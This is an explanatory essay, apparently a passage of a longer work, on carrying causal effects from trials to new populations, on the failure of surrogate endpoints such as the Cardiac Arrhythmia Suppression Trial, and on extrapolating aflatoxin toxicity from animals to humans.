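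Researchers also do not need to know every mediator. The formula for anaemia leaves out attendance, which causes no error as long as handing out tablets improves attendance equally in both districts. Suppose instead that children in the target district already attend every day, so tablets cannot improve their attendance. The diagram then needs a second square, pointing to attendance. If these children pass as often, at each anaemia status, as children without tablets did in the study, the true effect is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the prediction of 0.18 is more than twice as large. Researchers therefore need to measure the mediators that differ between settings and can ignore the rest.

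A longer chain of mediators can reduce the work further. Suppose tablets affect anaemia only by raising iron in the blood, and they raise it equally everywhere, but malaria weakens the link between iron and anaemia. For cases like this, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula that takes the treatment's effect on the earlier mediator from the study and only the link between the two mediators from the target. If nothing else confounds that link, the board can estimate it from children who have never taken a tablet.

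### Where the formula fails

The derivation fails if a square also points to the outcome. Suppose teachers in the target district are often absent, so that freedom from anaemia raises a child's chance of passing by only 0.1 instead of 0.4. The true effect is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.10 = 0.12, but the formula still predicts 0.18. The board cannot detect this error with blood tests, however many children it tests, because they measure anaemia, not its effect on passing.

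Exam results from the target might reveal it, but not if a hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and how they fare. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with a constructed example. Half of all people have a hidden trait, and only they choose to take the treatment. In the study city, the outcome occurs whenever treatment and trait differ, so a trial finds it in half of each group. In the target city, where nobody has run a trial, everyone has the outcome. This could be because the outcome occurs there regardless of treatment, or because it occurs whenever treatment and trait match, which they always do while people choose for themselves. If the city made everyone take the treatment, everyone would have the outcome under the first explanation, but only half would under the second. The trial in the study city and observation in both cities are consistent with either explanation.

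Confounding between treatment and mediator causes a different error. Suppose parents in the target district buy the tablets themselves, and parents who buy them also serve more meat. The share of children free of anaemia may then be 0.5 among those who take tablets and 0.1 among the others, even though the tablets only raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula would give 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 instead of 0.18. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised experiment could measure the treatment's effect on the mediator directly. It would cost more than observation, but here it could end with the blood tests. They also point out that the observed link between treatment and mediator may differ between two places only because the confounding differs. In that case the treatment has the same effect on the mediator in both places, and adjusting for the difference would be a mistake.

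By contrast, confounding between treatment and outcome does not bias this calculation if it bypasses the mediator. Parents who buy tablets may also pay for tutoring, but the pass rates in the formula come from the lottery, where tutoring is equally common in both groups.

The least obvious failure occurs when mediator and outcome share an unmeasured cause. In the previous section's example, only family income affected the exam: the richer half of the children passed with a chance of 0.8 and the poorer half with a chance of 0.2. Now take the lottery's results to a district that differs only in how children come to be anaemic:

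| | Study district | Target district |
|---|---|---|
| Richer children free of anaemia, with tablets | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Poorer children free of anaemia, with tablets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All children free of anaemia, with tablets | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pass rate of anaemic children with tablets | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pass rate of anaemia-free children with tablets | 0.575 | 0.65 |

Without tablets the two districts are alike, and in both, half the children pass with or without tablets. But the formula combines the study's pass rates with the target's anaemia rates, which gives 0.4 × 0.575 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.35 with tablets and 0.50 without. It therefore predicts that useless but harmless tablets would cut the pass rate by 15 points.

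The error arises because anaemia is related to income differently in the two districts. In the study district, every child who is still anaemic despite the tablets is poor. In the target district, malaria leaves some rich children anaemic too, so anaemic children there pass more often than those in the study district. Income affects exams in the same way in both districts, but because the causes of anaemia differ, so does the share of rich children among those with the same anaemia status.

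Two unrelated causes of the same thing generally become related once we look only at cases where that thing has a particular value. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of two coin tosses. The coins are independent, but if we know that at least one landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, we can infer that the second landed tails. In the selection diagram, the square and income both have arrows to anaemia, so fixing anaemia connects the square with income. If the researchers had measured income, they could have applied the formula to rich and poor children separately and would have found no effect in either group.

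For complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm that they prove will find a transport formula whenever the diagram allows one, and otherwise show that none exists. Its answer can still be wrong if the diagram is inaccurate.

### When researchers know the form of the mechanism

When a square points to the outcome, researchers can sometimes still calculate the effect if they know how the causes combine, which the arrows alone do not show. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate this with Huitfeldt's example of an imaginary Russian roulette trial. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of those assigned to play die during the trial, compared with 1% of those who do not play. In New York nobody plays, and 5% die over the same period. The problem is to calculate how many New Yorkers would die if everyone there had to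 play.

Death rates differ between the cities even without the game, so a square in the diagram points to death, and we can't transfer the effect using the diagram alone. But we also know that a person dies if the gun fires or if other causes would have killed him anyway. Whether the gun fires has nothing to do with his health, and only the other causes differ between the cities.

In Los Angeles, 99% would have survived without the game and 82.5% survive with it. The game therefore kills (0.99 − 0.825) / 0.99 = 1/6 of those who would otherwise live, as one would expect with six chambers. In New York it would kill a sixth of the 95% who would otherwise live:

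0.05 + 1/6 × 0.95 = 0.208

The death rate would be 20.8%. Carrying over the difference in death rates instead would give 21.5%, and carrying over their ratio would give 87.5%. Knowing the mechanism therefore also lets us choose the right scale, which here is the ratio of survival rates, because that ratio stays at 5/6. Even this ratio depends on a fact about the target, since New Yorkers might use revolvers with a different number of chambers.

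The calculation assumes that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, which is obvious for Russian roulette but not for most drugs. Cinelli and Pearl therefore drop this assumption. They keep only the assumption that the share of would-be survivors whom the treatment kills is the same in both cities, as is the share of those who would otherwise die whom it saves. The New York death rate must then lie between 16.8% and 20.8%. The width of this range depends only on the difference between the two cities' death rates without the treatment, so the range is narrow when the populations are similar.

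A trial in another city can narrow the range to a single number. If 25% of players and 10% of non-players died in Chicago, the results from the two trials give two equations for the two unknown shares. The only solution is that the game kills a sixth of would-be survivors and saves nobody. A second trial can also show that the assumption that each share is the same in both cities is false. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the equations would require the share saved to be −1.03, which is impossible.

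Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on three real trials of vitamin A supplements for children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. Vitamin A probably saves lives by making diseases such as measles and diarrhoea rarer or milder. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, 99.2% of children survived with the supplements and 98.9% without. In West Java, only 95.4% survived without them. If vitamin A never kills, the Aceh results predict that 96.7% of children in West Java would survive with supplements, with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 97.5%. The actual figure was 96.8%. Adding the difference in survival rates from Aceh to West Java's rate without supplements would have predicted about 95.7%. Cinelli and Pearl also used both Indonesian trials, without assuming that vitamin A never kills, to predict 98.9% survival in Nepal, which matched the observed figure.

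These predictions are good, but they depend on what children die of. If many die from causes that vitamin A cannot prevent, the two shares may differ from place to place. Cinelli and Pearl therefore advise caution where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of death.

### The Moving to Opportunity trial

Social programmes are a harder test, because nobody knows the form of their mechanisms so exactly. The most thoroughly studied case is Moving to Opportunity, a housing experiment that the US government ran with households in poor inner-city neighbourhoods of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Between 1994 and 1998 it assigned 4,604 households at random to one of three groups, according to *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence*. One group received ordinary rent vouchers, called Section 8 vouchers, for the private market. Another received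 vouchers valid only in low-poverty areas, which *Housing mobility protects against alcohol use for children with socioemotional health vulnerabilities* defines as areas where fewer than 10% of households were poor. The paper adds that this group also had help finding a home. The control group received no voucher.

Krasnova and colleagues report that 63% of families with ordinary vouchers and 48% of those with restricted vouchers used them to move. Researchers followed the families for 10 to 15 years. The treatment is the voucher, and the possible mediators include moving, the new neighbourhood, the children's schools and their friends.

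Girls in families with vouchers generally had better mental health than girls in the control group, while boys had worse. Kessler and colleagues found in 2014 that 6.2% of boys in the restricted-voucher group had post-traumatic stress disorder in the past year, compared with 1.9% of control boys. The figures for conduct disorder were 6.4% and 2.1%.

The effects of vouchers also seemed to differ by city. *The Price of Growing Up in a Low-Income Neighborhood*, a review, reports an analysis by Rudolph and colleagues in which vouchers made major depression more likely among boys in New York and less likely among boys in Chicago. *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects* (2023) looks at children who were five or younger when the trial began. Moving with a voucher was associated with a 2.5-point lower risk of behavioural problems in adolescence in New York (95% interval −5.9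 to 1.0 points) and a 0.1-point higher risk in Los Angeles (−3.6 to 3.9 points). These intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference between New York and Los Angeles.

The trial's evaluators concluded in their 2003 report, quoted in Rudolph's slides for a UCSF symposium, that five sites, differing in countless ways, were too few to disentangle the causes. Comparing only the cities' average results runs into this problem, as the small-loan trials showed. But transport methods draw on more information, because they use data on each family's characteristics, whether it moved and where its children went to school.

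Krasnova and colleagues note that receiving a voucher in Baltimore did not make families more likely to move, and that another housing programme was under way in the city at the same time. Records of who moved are enough to show that the first link of the mechanism was missing, even without data on mental health. Most later analyses exclude Baltimore.

### Predicting Chicago from Los Angeles and New York

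Rudolph, Levy and van der Laan (2019), in *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations*, extended the transport approach from total effects to the parts that operate through a mediator and the parts that don't. They used interventional effects, in which each person's mediator is drawn at random, because moving results from the voucher and affects both schooling and mental health. Their method takes the relationship between mediators and outcome from the study cities, and the families' characteristics, voucher use and mediators from the target city.

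Rudolph and Díaz applied an improved version to data on about 1,600 girls. The mediators were eight features of the girls' schooling, including school rankings, the poverty of fellow pupils and the number of times a girl changed home or school. The path from voucher through schooling reduced behavioural problems in Los Angeles and New York but increased them in Chicago by 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.7).

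They then predicted the Chicago result without using any outcomes from Chicago. One method predicted an increase of 0.4 points and another an increase of 1.5. The actual result was also an increase, whereas the effects in the other two cities were decreases. This suggests that schooling affected girls similarly in all three cities, and that the effect in Chicago was harmful because the families, their use of the vouchers or the schools they reached were different.

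However, the intervals around the predictions run from −1.5 to 2.4 points and from −1.5 to 4.2. A modest benefit in Chicago would also have fallen within them, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Rudolph and Díaz say the most tenuous assumption is that the mediators relate to the outcome in the same way across settings, since the local economy, the housing market or segregation could change that relationship. Missing records are a further weakness. *Disparate Effect Of Missing Mediators On Transportability of Causal Effects* (2024) calculates that the interval for a transported indirect effect in this trial includes zero if bias from missing mediator data is 0.29 or more on the R² measure it uses.

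### How much of the variation the mediators explain

Rudolph and colleagues had earlier found that differences in population and in voucher use explained some, but not all, of the variation between cities in effects on adolescent depression and anxiety. *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies* (Gilbert, Díaz and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure each source of variation separately. The June 2026 version of the paper covers about 2,100 boys who were under five when their families enrolled. The treatment is moving with a voucher, the outcome is any psychiatric disorder in the past year, and the mediator is whether a boy ever attended a school that was not high-poverty.

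Their method recombines the cities. It estimates what the effect would be with the population of one city, the schooling pattern of a second and the outcome relationship of a third. Four cities give 64 such combinations, counting those that use the same city more than once. The variation among the 64 estimates then divides into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
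| Characteristics of the boys and their families | 61.7% | 10.8 |
| How schooling responds to a move | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| How the outcome responds, for boys with the same characteristics and schooling | 32.8% | 10.6 |

The transport formula assumes that the quantity in the last row is zero. On these figures, adjusting a prediction from one city to another for population and schooling would correct for about two-thirds of the variation. Nearly all of that correction would come from family characteristics that researchers can record before anyone moves, and very little from the mediator.

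This doesn't show that mediators in general matter little. Gilbert and colleagues measured only one, and reduced it to yes or no. If vouchers also work through friendships or discrimination, and these differ between cities, the variation they cause is counted in the last row. Krasnova and colleagues point out that the trial never measured class discrimination, one of the suspected reasons for the harm to boys. Gilbert and colleagues also acknowledge that the shares depend partly on the order in which the method separates the sources.

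The other 2026 analysis, by Krasnova and colleagues, suggests that the outcome relationship also varies within cities. Its estimates differed between boys and girls and between disorders. The neighbourhood changes that seemed to raise boys' risk of mood disorders by 2 percentage points (interval 0 to 3) also appeared to lower their risk of disruptive-behaviour disorders by 3 points, though that interval runs from −9 to 3. If these estimates are right, anyone transferring the results must calculate separately for each sex and each disorder, because a neighbourhood mediator's effect on one disorder would not establish even the direction of its effect on another.

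Few other studies have tested such predictions. For *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* (2025), Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that had transferred an effect to a new population. Forty-four mainly introduced new methods. Of the 20 that applied existing methods to a practical question, only one examined mediators, and it used data from Moving to Opportunity.

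## When improving the mediator does not improve the outcome

The transport formula relies on a trial that measured both the mediator and the outcome. Drug trials often don't measure the outcome, because strokes and deaths can take years to accumulate. Researchers then measure a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. If it improves, they infer that the drug will help patients. According to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main result, depending on the disease and how strictly one defines the term.

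### Surrogates, mediators and predictors

A surrogate is any variable that researchers use in place of the outcome. It may be a mediator or only a predictor, which correlates with the outcome for any reason.

Eyelid colour in the iron-tablet example is only a predictor. It could still serve as a surrogate in a trial of the tablets, but it would be misleading in a trial of make-up. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes three possibilities: the treatment's whole effect on survival runs through the surrogate, only part of it does, or the treatment changes the surrogate and survival by unrelated routes.

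Some measures that predict an outcome well have failed as surrogates for it. People with HIV tend to fare worse when they have fewer CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell. But in *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) describes a large placebo-controlled trial in which the drug zidovudine affected CD4 counts without affecting mortality or the progress of the disease. She also describes a case of the opposite error, in which interferon gamma protected people with a rare immune disorder from serious infections but did not change the laboratory markers that researchers had expected to mediate its benefit.

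### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test. For a treatment T, a surrogate S and an outcome Y, it has four criteria:

1. T affects S.
2. T affects Y.
3. S and Y are associated.
4. Among people with the same value of S, T makes no difference to Y: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The fourth criterion is meant to show that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Researchers check this by regressing the outcome on both treatment and surrogate and seeing whether the treatment's coefficient disappears. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) that this check ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, which also bias mediation analysis, even in a randomised trial.

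This can mislead badly. In an invented example, half the patients are robust and half are frail, but nobody has recorded which, and a blood marker has no influence on recovery.

| | Robust patients | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a healthy marker, without the drug | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share with a healthy marker, with the drug | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of recovery without the drug | 0.6 | 0 |
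| Chance of recovery with the drug | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a healthy marker from 25% to 75% and the recovery rate from 30% to 50%. Among patients with a healthy marker, 60% recover whether or not they take the drug, and among the rest, 20% do. The marker therefore meets all four criteria exactly, although none of the drug's benefit comes through it. If a second drug improved the marker in the same patients and did nothing else, researchers relying on the marker would predict a recovery rate of 50%, but the actual rate would be 30%.

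The criteria also require data on the outcome. They can show that a surrogate would have given the right answer for a drug that researchers have already tested fully, but using the surrogate for the next drug is an extrapolation.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even point in the wrong direction. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment nevertheless does harm. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients with a healthy mediator from 0.2 to 0.8, with these chances of recovery:

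| | Unhealthy mediator | Healthy mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| With the drug | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The overall recovery rates are

- without the drug: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28
- with the drug: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.21

Someone who measured only the mediator, and assumed that treated patients recover as often as untreated ones with the same mediator value, would have predicted a recovery rate of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. Even if a stronger dose gave every patient a healthy mediator, only 25% would recover, which is fewer than without the drug.

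The mediator may still affect the outcome just as researchers hoped. If the assumptions of the mediation formula hold, the indirect effect is +0.12 and the direct effect is −0.19. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list a harmful direct path like this as one of three ways the paradox can arise.

Another reason is confounding of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of patients are robust and half are frail, and that 90% of robust patients have a high level of some marker, compared with 10% of frail ones. A high level lowers the chance of recovery from 80% to 70% in robust patients and from 20% to 10% in frail ones. Yet 64% of patients with a high level recover, compared with 26% of the others, because most patients with a high level are robust. A drug that gives everyone a high level would cut overall recovery from 45% to 40%.

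The paradox can also arise because a drug affects patients differently. Suppose patients die if a marker falls below 2, and everyone is at 5 without treatment. A drug that raises the marker to 8 in four-fifths of patients and lowers it to 1 in the rest increases the average to 6.6, but it kills a fifth of patients and saves no one, because everyone would have survived without it.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the paradox can occur with surrogates that meet earlier definitions of a good surrogate. One of these definitions is principal surrogacy, which *Informed decision‐making* describes as comparing outcomes within groups of people whose surrogate would respond to the treatment in the same way.

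*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule it out. S¹ and Y¹ are the surrogate and outcome with the treatment, and S⁰ and Y⁰ are the surrogate and outcome without it. Higher values are better.

1. Within each treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values do at least as well as those with lower ones.
2. For every threshold s, at least as many patients exceed it with the treatment as without: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s).
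3. At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with that value.

For recovery, the proof takes one line:

Σ P(Y¹ | S¹ = s) P(S¹ = s) ≥ Σ P(Y⁰ | S⁰ = s) P(S¹ = s) ≥ Σ P(Y⁰ | S⁰ = s) P(S⁰ = s)

The left side is the recovery rate with the treatment and the right side is the rate without it. The third condition gives the first inequality, and the other two give the second. For the drug that lowers recovery from 0.28 to 0.21, the middle term is the mistaken prediction of 0.52, and the first inequality fails.

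Hidden causes cannot invalidate this proof, because it uses only rates that a randomised trial could observe. Researchers can check the second condition with a trial that measures only the surrogate, and can partly check the first with records of untreated patients. Checking the third requires outcomes among people who took the drug, so for a new drug it must be assumed. VanderWeele suggested examining that assumption by asking about each route in turn. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the result as a subjective assessment, in which researchers can be more confident if they answer "probably not" to all three questions.

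### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart drugs. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and its main pumping chambers may then contract before they have filled. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes a summary of the reasoning for suppressing these extra beats: they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills, so drugs that suppress them should prevent sudden deaths. Observational studies seemed to support this. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that heart-attack survivors with more extra beats were more likely to die, however well their hearts pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats effectively, and their manufacturers estimated that more than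 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989.

Some experts had not accepted this reasoning. According to the philosopher Bennett Holman, whose account Leefmann relies on, even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the link between extra beats and sudden death, wanted to suppress them in only a minority of patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted suppression as sufficient evidence for approval after a conference whose chairman had drug-company support. Several FDA staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

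The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, entered the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

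The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

A safety board independent of the investigators and manufacturers saw these deaths in April 1989, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The relative risk was about 2.4 (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 3.7), and there was one extra death for every 21 people treated.

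The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and ended early again. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of long-term benefit.

CAST did not show that extra heartbeats are harmless, because its death rates fit two explanations. Suppressing the beats may have saved some patients while the drugs killed more in another way, or the beats may only have been a sign of a damaged heart.

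### Was the result of CAST itself carried too far?

The trial's report described its relevance to other patients as unknown. Guidelines nevertheless came to restrict flecainide in most people with structural heart disease, which includes narrowed coronary arteries, thickened heart walls and diseases of the heart muscle. Many of these people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that flecainide treats well. Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 argue that the restriction is too broad, including *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026).

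Their argument begins with how the drug probably killed patients. Flecainide slows electrical signals through the heart. In tissue short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the same muscle again, which can start a lethal rhythm. CAST's patients were especially vulnerable to this. Karakasis and colleagues report that 79% of those on the drugs had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and 34% had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Only 21% had a left ventricle that pumped out more than half its blood with each beat.

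Results within CAST suggest that poor blood supply mattered more than scarring from the heart attack, which could also disrupt the signals. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues compared patients with and without electrocardiogram Q waves, which usually indicate a larger scar. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* gives the relative risks from the drugs as 8.7 in patients without Q waves and 1.7 in patients with them (p = 0.03). Tsiachris and colleagues add that patients with an inherited disease that scars the right side of the heart, usually without a shortage of blood, tolerate flecainide well.

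Newer studies offer some direct support. Karakasis and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on other rhythm drugs. But they also cite a larger study, of 5,661 patients, in which drugs of flecainide's class were associated with worse event-free survival than sotalol among patients with obstructed coronary arteries (hazard ratio 3.80, 95% interval 1.67 to 8.67).

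Li, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide use before and after CAST*, take a more conservative view. They reviewed 453 studies of flecainide and found that the share involving heart-attack survivors fell from 6.2% before CAST to 1.2% afterwards. Later studies mostly enrolled people with atrial fibrillation and otherwise normal hearts, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing these patients' safety records with those of earlier patients. They consider the current restrictions consistent with the risks CAST found, but accept that the inherited scarring disease may be an exception. *When Rhythm Control Backfires* notes that American and European guidelines still cite CAST in limiting the drug.

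The critics are right that CAST provides no direct evidence about people whose hearts have a good blood supply. But their evidence that flecainide is safe for such people is weak, as Karakasis and colleagues largely concede. Doctors tend to give flecainide to healthier patients, which could explain these patients' lower death rate even if the drug does some harm. The rest of the critics' case depends on a comparison of subgroups and a plausible mechanism, and a plausible mechanism also persuaded doctors to prescribe the drug to heart-attack survivors.

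The randomised trial ReCAST AF should provide better evidence. Belgium authorised it in June 2026, according to *Randomized Evaluation of fleCAinide safety vs. STandard of care*, its entry in CTIS, the European Union's register of clinical trials. The trial will assign 988 people with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, but no sign of poor blood supply, to flecainide or to other rhythm drugs. The main outcome combines deaths, severe side effects that end treatment, and unplanned admissions for heart failure or acute coronary disease. Because no group receives a placebo, the trial can show that flecainide is about as safe as the alternatives, but not that it is harmless. Tundra Space's *Randomized Evaluation of fleCAinide Safety Versus STandard of Care* lists its planned completion as December 2029.

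### Why blood pressure has fared better

Blood pressure seems to be a similar surrogate. High blood pressure predicts strokes and heart attacks, a plausible mechanism connects them, and lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit. Yet Ellenberg wrote as early as 1993 that new drugs for high blood pressure needed only to be shown to lower it.

For blood pressure, by contrast, researchers had run randomised trials that counted strokes and heart attacks, and both fell when drugs lowered the pressure. The drugs also worked in different ways. Diuretics, for instance, make the body shed salt and water, while beta blockers slow the heart. A harmful side effect of one type, or a benefit unrelated to blood pressure, would be unlikely to recur in all the others. When all the types prevent strokes, lower blood pressure is the most likely common reason.

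Before CAST, researchers knew that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the trial's drugs suppressed them, but no adequate trial had shown that suppressing them prevented deaths. Maloney notes that beta blockers did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A treatment's effect on extra beats was therefore a poor guide to its effect on survival.

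Statisticians can measure this kind of agreement by recording the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each past trial. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use the pattern across trials to estimate the chance that the next treatment will improve the surrogate and still do harm. That chance can be substantial even when the correlation is strong. Suppose past drugs' effects on survival have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.9 with their effects on the surrogate. If the average drug improves survival by 2 points, a new drug with an average effect on the surrogate has about a 1% chance of reducing survival. If the average benefit is half a point, the chance is 28%.

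This calculation assumes that the new drug resembles those in the earlier trials. Ellenberg warns that a surrogate that is valid for one class of treatments may not be valid for treatments with a different mechanism. Blood pressure's long record as a surrogate is therefore better evidence about another diuretic than about the first drug to lower blood pressure in a new way.

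## Comparing mechanisms without already knowing the answer

Toxicologists cannot test a suspected carcinogen on people, so they test it on animals and then judge whether the result holds for humans. One way to do this is to check whether the substance acts by the same mechanism in both. But if researchers could check every step of the mechanism in humans, they would already know whether the substance harms people and would not need the animal tests. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks had already raised it in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), which discusses animals as models of human disease.

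### The circle as an argument

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the circle with a treatment X that acts on an outcome Y through a single mediator Z. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The study and target settings may differ in ways that change the effect, so a result from the study alone does not justify a belief about the target.
2. To justify that belief, researchers must show that the mechanism X → Z → Y also operates in the target.
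3. To show this, they must learn that X changes Z in the target and that Z changes Y there.
4. Anyone who has learned both facts can conclude that X changes Y in the target, without using the study.
5. Extrapolation is therefore either unjustified or unnecessary.

Premise 4 has exceptions. In Miles's school, both links existed but in different children, so the tablets helped nobody. Such cases make extrapolation harder, because the effect would be uncertain even if the links matched completely.

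Simple induction is an attempt to escape the circle by denying premise 1, while Steel denies premise 3. A third option is to accept the argument and change the target to fit the study. Before the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, economists tested several sets of rules in the laboratory, and the Commission adopted the ones that worked best. Russo (2009) reports in *Comparative process tracing* that the real auction went as expected. But Reiss (2018) points out in *Against external validity* that this approach works only for new institutions that can be built to resemble the experiment. It doesn't help with extrapolating from rats to humans, since the human liver can't be rebuilt to resemble a rat's.

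### Simple induction

Simple induction assumes that an effect carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This is sensible for some effects. Parachutes, for example, prevent injuries in every population because, as Reiss notes, their effect is large enough to outweigh any differences in how fragile people's bones are.

Reiss argues that for most other effects, the rule either never applies or is unreliable. Two populations always differ in some way, so if any difference counts as a reason for doubt, the rule never permits an extrapolation. If only compelling reasons count, it permits many false ones, because researchers often know too little about the target to have such a reason. Trott points out that the rule, oddly, lets researchers extrapolate more freely the less they know about the two populations.

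The rule can also give contradictory answers. Aflatoxin, a poison found in mouldy food, causes liver cancer in rats but not in adult mice. Someone applying the rule would conclude that it causes cancer in humans if they started from the rats, but not if they started from the mice. To choose between these conclusions, researchers need to know which animal resembles humans in the relevant respects, which brings them back to premise 2.

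### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel's alternative is comparative process tracing. Researchers first learn the whole mechanism in the model, the animal or population they can experiment on. They then identify the stages where the target might differ in a way that would change the result, and compare only those. For a suspected carcinogen, metabolism is an obvious stage to compare, because how the body processes a compound often determines whether it causes cancer.

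*Models and mechanisms*, which proposes the same method, sets two tests for any account of how to extrapolate from animals to humans. The account must explain how to show that an animal is a suitable model despite limited information about humans, and how to extrapolate when the animal and humans differ in causally relevant ways. An account that requires the animal to match humans in every relevant respect fails the second test, because no animal does.

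Researchers can often reduce the number of comparisons further by looking at a late stage of the mechanism. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain from exposure, C, to cancer, Y:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose that species are most likely to differ at stages Z and E. Researchers then need to examine only E, the later stage, in the target. If exposure changes E there, the earlier stages either work as they do in the model or differ in ways that don't block the effect. If E doesn't change, something earlier has blocked the effect, but researchers can't tell where from this test.

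This works only if E is a bottleneck, a stage on every path from exposure to outcome. Anaemia is not a bottleneck for the iron tablets, because they also act through attendance. Suppose that in a new district the tablets relieve anaemia exactly as they did in the study, which adds 0.24 to the pass rate, but also upset children's stomachs so that they stay at home, which subtracts 0.30. Blood tests would show the same effect on anaemia in both districts, but the tablets would lower the pass rate in the new one by 0.06.

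The comparison also leaves the last link, from E to Y, unchecked. In the target, E is a surrogate for the outcome, and it can fail, as extra heartbeats did in CAST. Steel's method is therefore most convincing when there are independent reasons to trust that link, as there are for the link between DNA mutations and cancer.

Steel states the conditions for the inference in a theorem, which Russo summarises. The treatment must raise the outcome in the model, and its paths there must not push the outcome in opposite directions. In at least some members of the target population, at least one of the mechanism's paths from treatment to outcome must also be unblocked. If these conditions hold, the treatment also raises the outcome in the target. The inference would still fail if an opposing path existed only in the target, like the upset stomachs. When it succeeds, it shows that the substance raises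 the risk for some people, but not how many or by how much.

### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Aflatoxins are poisons that certain moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. The most potent is aflatoxin B1, which scientists discovered after contaminated groundnut meal poisoned turkeys in 1960. Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, describe how widely animals differ in their response to it. Of trout that ate feed with 8 parts per billion, 70% had liver tumours a year later. Rats developed more tumours at higher doses. Swiss mice, a standard laboratory strain, developed none even at 150,000 parts per billion. (Infant mice do develop tumours, so the resistance is limited to adults.)

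People who had eaten aflatoxin also had more liver cancer. But many of them carried hepatitis B, another leading cause of liver cancer, so the correlation did not show that aflatoxin was responsible. A trial would have been unethical, so toxicologists wanted to know whether humans process aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes oxidise it into an epoxide, an unstable compound that can bind to DNA. In phase II, other enzymes make the epoxide harmless, mainly by attaching glutathione to it, and the body then excretes the product.

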